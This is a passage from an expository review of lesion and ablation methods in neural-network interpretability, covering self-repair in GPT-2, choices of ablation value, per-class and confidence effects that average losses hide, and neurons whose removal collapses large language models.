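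Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is the general explanation. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then reduced these neurons' signal in steps, down to zero and on to its opposite, rather than simply deleting the neurons. The response downstream was close to a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should stay at its resting level for a while and then jump. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those pushed less against the verdict, or more in favour of it, as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three levels of the signal predicted the response at intermediate levels with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

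This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works the same way. Apart from a smaller test on GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues studied one task, and they chose the 81 components because each had a readable link to words for truth or falsehood. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation of self-repair unlikely.

The disagreement affects whether the removed head counts as replaceable. If a later head starts doing the lost work, the removed head was at least partly replaceable. If removing the head only reduces opposition from other components, the score may hold up just as well even though no other component can do that work. The size of the self-repair therefore doesn't show whether the head was replaceable.

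### Finding the backups

The best-documented backup heads are in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The model is given sentences to complete, such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Three heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Mary's lead over John fell only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

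To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the eight heads at their original outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate losses. The eight heads therefore do seem to take over lost work, although "backup" is slightly misleading because they were already contributing 0.57. Their contribution also grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers, which fits the proportional response that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

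Gong and colleagues prove that single lesions cannot always find backup components. In the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity and gradient, and lesioning either one alone can cause zero loss, so no score based on those measurements can separate them. Gong and colleagues instead lesion each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once without, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads instead of the name movers did similar damage but did not reveal the backups.

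However, the researcher has to know which components to remove first, and the evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the growth in a head's effect agreed with an independent measure of repair, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

The same task also shows something like a Sprague effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit with outputs from a different prompt, and the correct name's lead fell by about 4.7 logits. When they did this to all 144 heads, the lead fell by only 3.68 logits, so disabling the other 118 heads undid some of the damage.

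A lesion may also seem harmless because many components share the work and the score is too coarse to register the loss of one. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models on questions about images that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads favour the learned answer. Of the answers that changed when the researchers removed all 21, 85.5% did not change when they removed any one head alone. But in the models tested, removing a single head reduced the learned answer's lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits. Measuring the lead therefore reveals each head's contribution, which a researcher would usually miss by recording only the final answer.

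### Equal damage, unequal loss

Self-repair also makes it risky to compare losses between networks. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the same name-completion task in six Pythia models, which share their training data but range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name and broke the result down as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

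*D* is the direct contribution that the lesion removes, and *H* is the harm that reaches the output. The other terms are repairs. *R* comes from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and suppress it less after the lesion, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and *N* comes from the final normalisation.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the same deficit, *D* = 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, the repairs added about 0.55, so the correct name had a slightly larger lead than before the lesion. In the largest, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained lost. A researcher who compared only the overall losses would conclude that the retrieval heads matter in the large model and not in the small one, even though the lesions removed equal contributions.

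Much of the difference comes from suppression. In the smallest model, the suppressing heads normally lower the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, so the lesion can remove a lot of suppression. In the largest, they lower it by only 0.2. The largest model still has backups, since preventing selected heads from adjusting increased the harm by about 0.30 logits. But the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07 logits, possibly because some of their changes cancelled out. These results come from one kind of templated sentence, and the trend is uneven between neighbouring model sizes.

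### What a Shapley value still leaves out

A Shapley analysis can credit backups that single lesions miss, because it includes combinations in which the main components are already gone. But it averages over those combinations, and very different arrangements can have the same average. Besides the OR gate, Chen and colleagues describe an AND gate, in which the network needs both components, and an adder, in which each supplies part of the result. If the full score is 1 and each component of the adder contributes half, the figures for component A are as follows:

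| Arrangement | Loss when only A is removed | Gain when only A is restored | A's Shapley value | Interaction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Adder | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| AND gate | 1 | 0 | ½ | +1 |

"Restored" means the researcher starts with both components removed and puts A back. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the loss and the gain, so it is one half in every row. Chen and colleagues recommend testing in both directions and comparing the results, which distinguishes the three arrangements.

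The last column shows the pairwise measure that Fakhar and Hilgetag used to analyse their network. It is the value of A and B together, minus the value of each when the other is missing. A negative result means that the two overlap, and a positive result means that they achieve more together than separately. For the OR gate, the calculation is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

In larger networks, averaging can also give a component a high value because it is useful in badly damaged networks that nobody would run. In a random order, a component has on average half of the others before it, so many of the combinations are networks with large parts missing. This matters if the researcher wants to know how the intact network works, rather than how it would perform after extensive damage.

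Even the interaction figure describes only how two components affect a score. Fakhar and Hilgetag state that a Shapley value does not show what computation an element performs. They had to record activity to discover that their most important connection acted as a brake. Dixit and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their contribution maps can link a filter to the teeth in a picture but do not explain how the filter helps draw them. In the OR gate, A's value would be one half whether the signal it shared with B marked an edge in an image or a name in a sentence.

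## Does it matter how and when a component is removed?

Every loss and every Shapley value depends on what the researcher puts in the missing component's place. There are four common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the component had on some other input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation sets it to the constant that does the least harm on average.

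*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed optimal ablation, which usually starts from the component's average output and adjusts that value step by step until the damage stops shrinking. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, uses the same procedure.

None of these replacement values depends on the current input, so each method removes all the information the component's output carries about that input. Counterfactual ablation, which is related to resampling, removes less. The researcher takes the replacement value from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names, so the output keeps whatever information the two inputs share.

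### A unit that always outputs 5

Suppose a unit *u* outputs 5 whatever the input. A later unit also receives a signal *s*, which is 1 for pictures of cats and 0 for pictures of dogs, and computes

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; s + u - 5)$$

With *u* = 5, the output is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. Setting *u* to zero makes the output 0 for both, so it no longer distinguishes them. Replacing *u* with its average changes nothing, because the average is 5. Resample and optimal ablation also change nothing.

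Zeroing *u* shows that the network relies on receiving the 5. Replacing it with its average shows that *u* doesn't distinguish between inputs, since a fixed number works just as well. Someone who saw only the zeroing result might call *u* a cat detector. If they saw only the averaging result, they might delete *u* to save computation, which would break the network unless they also removed the "− 5" from the later unit.

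*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few extremely large values in the internal state of LLaMA2-7B. At a middle layer, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values with a median size of about 0.2, but up to four of them are far larger. The largest averages about 2,557 and varies little between texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting these four values to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity, and lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm.

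A large, nearly constant value does not necessarily matter, though. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. Replacing the values with their mean was almost always harmless. Zeroing them raised perplexity from 7.26 to about 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B, a difference that mean ablation alone would not have revealed. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that would predict which models would collapse.

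Most components have an output with a constant part and a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The two methods should therefore agree when a component's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern for units involved in grammar. In five language models with average activations near zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

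Sometimes the ablation method makes little practical difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five specific attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

### Missing information and active disruption

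Zeroing a neuron can introduce misleading information as well as remove useful information. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 when a statement is true and 4 when it is false, so that a neutral value would be 5. Zero is on the same side of 5 as the "false" output of 4, but five times as far away. Setting the neuron to zero therefore sends later layers an exaggerated "false" signal for every statement.

Ahmad and colleagues put all these methods on one scale, which they call the dose. If a component has the value *a* on the current input and *a′* on a matched input with the opposite answer, then replacing it with *v* gives the dose

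$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses it. For a true statement in the example, zeroing the neuron's output gives a dose of 2(5 − 0)/(4 − 6) = −5. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with its overall average of 5, gives a dose of 0 here, but not for every pair of statements. If a true statement produces 5.6 and its false partner 5.4, mean ablation gives the true statement a dose of −5. So a researcher who applies the same ablation to many inputs may be giving each one a different dose.

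Resampling uses values that the component actually produces, but they may not fit with the rest of the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two units whose joint activity always lies within a circle of radius *r*. The states (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both occur naturally. Taking the first unit's value from the first state and the second unit's value from the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre and never occurs. Grant and colleagues prove that some such mixture will fall outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes.

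Later layers can behave unexpectedly in states that never occurred in training. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, where a positive score means A. One of its units computes

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

and outputs 0 for all four inputs the network normally receives. They then add the average difference between the two classes to a B input, a common way to test what separates them. For one of the two B inputs, the answer changes to A only because the silent unit switches on. The experiment seems to confirm a theory about how the network recognises A, but no natural A input uses that unit.

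A lesion can have the same effect. In this network *x*₃ is 1 for every input, so it is a smaller version of the unit that always outputs 5. Setting it to zero switches the silent unit on for both A inputs, and their scores rise from 0.25 and 0.5 to 1.25 and 1.5. The scores for B stay at 0. Every answer is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change, even though most of the score for A now comes from a unit that is normally off. The lesion's effect could also stay hidden until conditions change. In an extended version of the network, Grant and colleagues show that a newly active unit can combine with a context signal, normally too weak to matter, to produce a third answer.

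An unnatural state can be harmless. If the later weights cancel a change, it has no effect on anything after them. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling the harmless cases from the harmful ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives one reason this is hard. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions work for the right reason, so there are no known answers to check a method against.

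### Using the least harmful constant

Li and Janson call removing information "deletion" and inserting misleading information "spoofing". Their simplest example has two possible inputs and a component that the model relies on completely to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of one half. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can therefore occur without an unusual internal state, since the inserted value is one the component normally produces.

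Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. If *M*(*x*) is the intact model's output and *M*(*x*; *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, the best constant is

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

where 𝓛 measures how far the damaged model's output is from the intact model's. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm than *a*\*. A randomly drawn replacement has a loss equal to the average over the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. All these methods also remove the same information. So if zero ablation costs more than optimal ablation, the extra loss must come from what the zero inserted.

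Three invented units show how the methods differ. The first always outputs 5, as before. The second outputs +1 or −1 equally often, but later steps use only its absolute value. The third has an output, *u*, of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the network takes (1 + *u*)/2 as the probability of a cat.

| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
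| ±1, only the size matters | Harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| ±1, the sign marks cat or dog | Loss of 0.69 | Loss of 0.69 | Infinite loss | Loss of 0.69 |

In the second row, the average is 0, a value the unit never produces. Zero and mean ablation therefore give the same result, and both are wrong if the researcher wants to know whether the network uses the unit's information. Their agreement rules out a missing constant as the explanation for the performance loss, but the loss could still come from disruption. Li and Janson show that the average is the best constant when the rest of the network is linear and the loss function is squared error, but it can be arbitrarily bad otherwise.

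Li and Janson measured how much the choice of ablation method matters for the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using a version of the name-completion task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling, and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. About eight ninths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was therefore disruption. The choice of method also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the older methods where a good matched input exists. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation, 0.83 with that from mean ablation, and 0.91 with that from optimal ablation.

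The removal method can also change how good a whole circuit looks. Researchers had already worked out by hand which connections GPT-2 Small uses for this task. When Li and Janson used the older methods to disable everything outside a circuit, their search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85% lower than the handmade one's. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower.

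The separation is not complete. Li and Janson acknowledge that some components may have no neutral value. Even the best constant would then mislead later layers to some extent, and the loss would overstate the missing information. The loss could also understate it, because the search for a harmless constant may find one that activates a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson think this is unlikely on complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but that argument seems weaker given the backup heads already known in this model.

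Optimal ablation also excludes, by design, any reliance on a constant. Under this method, almost all of LLaMA2-7B's collapse after four values were set to zero counts as disruption, because fixing those values at their averages did no harm. That is the right answer for a researcher looking for where a model handles information about its input, but someone planning to cut those values out of the model would need the zeroing result.

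Training with dropout can also make zero a neutral replacement, because the network learns to treat a zero as a missing value. Li and Janson object that this produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to understand, with more duplicated work.

### Before, during and after training

The same objection applies whenever a network is trained after a lesion, because the surviving weights change too. What we can learn from a lesion therefore depends on when it is made.

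| When the component is missing | Question |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | Can a network learn the task without it, and how reliably? |
| From partway through training | Has the half-trained network come to depend on it? |
| After training, with the weights fixed | Does this finished network depend on it? |
| After training, followed by retraining | Can the remaining components learn to do without it? |

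Removing the same component in different ways or at different times can give sharply different results. Von Economo neurons are large, fast cells in two regions of the human brain, and people with one form of dementia lose them early. In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) built a spiking network with 2,000 ordinary neurons connected to one another and 40 neurons modelled loosely on these cells. The 40 received the input directly and sent their output straight to the final layer. The network had to tell high-activity spike patterns from low-activity ones. This task had no social content, despite the paper's title, and Keskin does not claim to model social cognition.

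Keskin trained 20 networks with the special neurons and then disabled these neurons without retraining. Accuracy barely changed in 16 of the networks. It fell by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points in three, and from 98.9% to 62.0% in the last. The average fall was 2.1 points, and that last network accounts for about 1.8 of them. An average over networks can mislead much as an average over inputs can.

In a separate experiment, Keskin trained 50 pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, but only one had the special neurons. Of the networks with these neurons, 49 learned the task, which Keskin defined as reaching 80% accuracy, compared with 35 of those without. The networks that learned the task performed about equally well, at 99.0% with the neurons and 98.6% without. Keskin concludes that the neurons act as scaffolding, helping a network learn but usually becoming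 unnecessary afterwards. A researcher who lesioned only fully trained networks would have missed this role in most cases.

The failure rate without the neurons is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. Keskin reports that only two of the first 25 networks trained without them failed, so 13 of the other 25 did. If the order of the runs made no difference, the chance of so few failures in the first half would be less than one in a thousand. A further 13 networks never had the neurons, and none of them failed. Keskin calls this consistent with a 30% failure rate, but at that rate the chance of no failures is about 1%. The neurons may well help, but it would be unwise to rely on the size of the effect until someone repeats the experiment.

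Keskin also removed the neurons partway through training, which lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Two of 13 networks failed after removal at epoch 5, one of 12 at epoch 10, and one of 12 at epoch 25. With one set of starting weights, the network reached 99.5% accuracy when the neurons were absent throughout, but only 53.0% when they were removed at epoch 5. Keskin attributes this to the other neurons having begun to adapt to signals that then vanished. That is plausible for this network, but four failures in 37 runs are too few to show when such dependence usually forms.

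It is also unclear whether anything specific to Von Economo neurons was responsible. Keskin did not test a network with plain connections from input to output in their place, and describes this as the most important missing control. Such a shortcut might help learning because error signals can bypass the recurrent part of the network. Keskin expected learning signals in the recurrent connections to be weaker without the shortcut, but they were about 1.5 times as large.

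### Retraining after the damage

Some components show the reverse pattern, in which the finished network depends heavily on them but can learn to work without them. In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) studied an image network trained to recognise 1,714 people's faces and 423 categories of object. They defined face units as the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most harmed face recognition. Disabling these units lowered face accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%. The drop is large partly because they selected the units for the harm their removal caused.

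Miao and Dobs then retrained the network with the face units permanently disabled, and accuracy on faces returned to its original level or higher. It also recovered when they permanently disabled the corresponding object units too, provided the retraining included both tasks. Unlike self-repair, this recovery required the weights to change. The original lesion showed that the finished network relied on those particular filters to recognise faces, but not that recognising faces requires them.

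The source of the new ability is less certain. The network does not seem to have repurposed the object units, because disabling them after retraining harmed object recognition about as much as before. But Miao and Dobs did not identify which units had become responsive to faces, so face recognition may have come to depend on a new specialised group or on units spread more widely. When they disabled units only at the start of retraining and then let them recover, the network largely went back to using the old object units. It returned to the old face units more fully when it had to relearn both tasks than when it relearned faces alone.

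In animals, an experimenter cannot hold the brain's connections fixed while testing the effects of damage. Mohler and Wurtz's animals recovered much of their ability to detect visual targets within a month or two of losing the primary visual cortex. Testing soon after surgery comes closer to measuring what the brain relied on before the damage, because results two months later also reflect how well the rest of the brain has adapted.

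## Which different jobs can a single loss figure hide?

A component can matter a great deal for a few inputs and hardly at all for the rest. Removing it then barely changes the average loss over a large test set, just as removing a component that does very little would. In 2018, two groups studying image classifiers reached opposite conclusions about the value of studying single units, largely because one looked at average performance and the other also looked at each image class separately.

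### Selective units in image classifiers

Researchers had found many units that respond strongly to one kind of image, and some hoped to understand networks by studying such units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether these units matter more than others. They gave each unit a class selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

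Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0. If a unit's activity averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else, it scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues used three networks. A small one classified handwritten digits, an 11-layer one sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a 50-layer one sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the change in the network's loss on test images.

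If selective units were more important, removing them should have done more damage. But the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mostly because of a pattern in the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them could be a misleading way to understand a network.

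They also noted that a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score, so they repeated the analysis with a measure that would detect such units and got similar results. They acknowledged that they had not tested units that respond to a feature, such as a wheel or a texture, rather than to a class.

### Damage class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the lesion experiments in networks that classified ImageNet photographs or 365 kinds of scene. They too found that the average effect was small. In the scene network they examined most closely, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. But they also calculated the change in accuracy for each class.

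One unit in that network responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the mean of the class drops. With *K* classes and a drop of *d<sub>k</sub>* in class *k*,

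$$\text{overall drop} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k$$

For the bed unit, an overall drop of 0.2 points across 365 classes means the class drops add up to about 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those. The other 363 classes account for the remaining 35, an average of about 0.1 points each.

The average hides even more when there are 1,000 classes. Zhou and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 50 images per class, or 50,000 in all. If removing unit X causes 25 extra errors, all in one class, accuracy on that class falls by 50 points, but overall accuracy falls by only 25/50,000, or 0.05 points. If removing unit Y causes one extra error in each of 25 classes, overall accuracy also falls by 0.05 points, but no class loses more than 2 points. Removing a unit that causes one extra error in each of 50 classes would lower overall accuracy by 0.1 points, twice as much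 as removing X.

Selectivity was a much better guide to these concentrated losses. Removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the class it affected most. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer of the scene network, removing the unit lowered performance on some class by over 10 points. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most, based on a unit's properties. It was right about 38% of the time on networks not used in its training, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

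Searching 365 classes for the worst drop can turn up a large one by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random combinations of units' activity, and the worst-affected class usually lost less than when they removed single units. Some of the damage therefore does seem to reflect specialisation of the units themselves.

Averaging does not explain the whole dispute. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 50-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which is large enough to notice. Morcos and colleagues also trained their convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales units' activity. Zhou and colleagues found that it reduces the class-specific information in individual units, so the two groups were partly studying different kinds of network.

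A class-by-class loss doesn't reveal what a unit computes either. Removing the bed unit hurt performance on youth hostels most, but calling it a youth-hostel unit would repeat the mistake of naming a transistor after Donkey Kong. Zhou and colleagues connected the unit with beds by looking at the images that activated it most. The classes most affected by its removal supported that interpretation because beds help identify them.

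Leavitt and Morcos later tested whether networks need to learn selective units by penalising selectivity during training. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that single-unit lesions cannot answer this question, because they test only trained networks. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn selectivity, and that learning it sometimes impaired performance. The bed unit can still be important in a network that has already learned to use it.

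### Neurons that change confidence

Measuring accuracy separately for every class would still miss a component that changes how sure a network is without changing its answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons of this kind, which other researchers had named entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

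$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when many tokens seem plausible.

Entropy neurons are in the last MLP block of a language model, and they work as follows:

1. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the model's running total.
2. A matrix will later convert that total into logits. In GPT-2 Small, the total consists of 768 numbers and the matrix produces 50,257 logits. About a dozen directions in the total have almost no effect on any logit, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.
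3. LayerNorm comes before the matrix. Because the neuron has made the total larger, LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number.
4. All the logits therefore shrink by roughly the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the probabilities move closer together.

In symbols, let *x* be the rest of the total, *v* the neuron's vector, *a* its activity, *W* the matrix and σ(*a*) the number LayerNorm divides by. Ignoring some constant terms, and because *Wv* is close to zero, the logits are

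$$\frac{W(x + a v)}{\sigma(a)} \approx \frac{\sigma(0)}{\sigma(a)} \cdot \frac{Wx}{\sigma(0)}$$

The last fraction is what the logits would be if the neuron were inactive. The neuron's only effect is to multiply them by σ(0)/σ(*a*), which is less than 1 when the neuron enlarges the total.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activity and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the total effect by letting LayerNorm adjust, and the direct effect by holding LayerNorm's divisor at its value in the intact model. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Measuring only what these neurons add directly to the logits would therefore greatly underestimate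 their effect on the loss.

Entropy neurons seem to commonly act through LayerNorm, but to different degrees. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

### When help and harm cancel

Lower confidence helps when the model is wrong but hurts when it is right. Suppose a model chooses among three tokens, A, B and C. Their logits are 4, 2 and 0 without an entropy neuron, and 2, 1 and 0 with it. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability.

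| Correct token | Probability, intact | Probability, neuron removed | Loss, intact | Loss, neuron removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 87% | 0.408 | 0.143 | −0.265 |
| B | 24% | 12% | 1.408 | 2.143 | +0.735 |
| C | 9% | 2% | 2.408 | 4.143 | +1.735 |

The model predicts A in every case. If A is correct 74 times out of 100 and B the other 26, removing the neuron changes the average loss by

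$$0.74 \times (-0.265) + 0.26 \times 0.735 \approx -0.005$$

Removing the neuron cuts the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 and changes the loss on every prediction. Accuracy stays at 74%, so the neuron would appear to do nothing if we measured only accuracy.

Stolfo and colleagues avoided this cancellation by ignoring the sign of each change before averaging:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|\mathcal{L}_{\text{intact}}(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{lesioned}}(x)|\,\big]$$

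In the example, the absolute average is about 0.39, but it cannot distinguish a helpful neuron from a harmful one. Separate averages for right and wrong predictions would show both the size and the direction of the neuron's effect.

The real neurons follow the same pattern. Stolfo and colleagues limited one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small to its average activity. The loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the penalty. They describe this as hedging. It was strongest when a passage was repeated, which makes language models very confident about what comes next. Limiting the neuron in those cases reduced the entropy by up to 70%.

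Even an entropy score would not identify the mechanism. Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which change confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is. One such neuron in Pythia 410M reduces confidence by moving the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens. It does this by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them too often. Removing either this neuron or an entropy neuron can make the model more confident, but only the entropy neuron works mainly by rescaling all the logits together.

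### Testing the neurons without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons depend on LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model that lacks it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made this testable in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced its varying divisor with a constant, in one place at a time, and trained the model a little further after each change. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals.

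In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their averages reduced entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same three neurons still had large weights and wrote mostly in directions the output matrix barely responds to, but lesioning them changed neither entropy nor loss.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism and shows why a component's weights alone do not determine its role. The neurons kept their characteristic weights, but the later step that made their output useful was gone. Baroni and colleagues also gave a copy of the model extra training with LayerNorm left in place. The neurons had a weaker effect in that copy but did not stop working, so the extra training explains only part of the change.

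In GPT-2 XL, the largest model, lesioning the top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. The models without LayerNorm were overconfident, but losing these neurons did not fully explain it. When Baroni and colleagues lesioned the neurons in a version of GPT-2 Small that still had LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two versions' losses still differed by about 0.06.

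Their work also includes a case where averaging exaggerated a difference. On one large collection of text, GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 2.44 with LayerNorm and 130.22 without it, but the medians were 1.01 and 1.09. Three of the 10,000 texts caused the large gap between the means, because the model without LayerNorm was far too confident in its predictions after some unusual formatting characters. Someone comparing only the means would have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 XL could not function without LayerNorm.

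### When a few neurons bring down everything

A very large loss can be as hard to interpret as a very small one. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for small groups of neurons whose removal causes a collapse. The groups contained between 3 and 45 neurons.

On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 7.4 to 101 in the mildest collapse and from about 10 to more than 10<sup>21</sup> in the most extreme. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, scores on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions, all fell to zero.

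Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons control core language processing rather than particular tasks. The lesions show that the models depend on these groups of neurons for much more than one task, but reveal very little about what the neurons compute. Like the transistors that each stopped all three games, the neurons could be doing quite different jobs. When every score is zero, no differences between tasks remain to help separate one job from another.

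The zeros also don't measure the individual abilities. One of the seven tests, GPQA Diamond, has four possible answers to each science question, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the damaged models no longer produced usable answers, but it is unclear whether they still had any of the relevant knowledge.

In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, removing all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million, but removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Qin and colleagues describe the neurons as a tightly coupled circuit and suggest that the remaining ones can partly compensate for those removed. Any one of the four was nearly enough to keep perplexity low, so the group resembles a four-input OR gate.

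The collapse may also have come from setting the neurons to zero, as Qin and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B that zeroing can wreck a model merely by removing a constant. Qin and colleagues repeated their lesions at three levels of numerical precision and got nearly identical results, which makes rounding errors an unlikely explanation. But removing a large constant that later layers rely on would do damage at any precision. Fixing the neurons at their average values would test this.

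### Recording the kind of error

Less severe lesions leave errors that researchers can compare. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, classified such errors by the symptoms of aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. They studied five versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, each with about one billion parameters.

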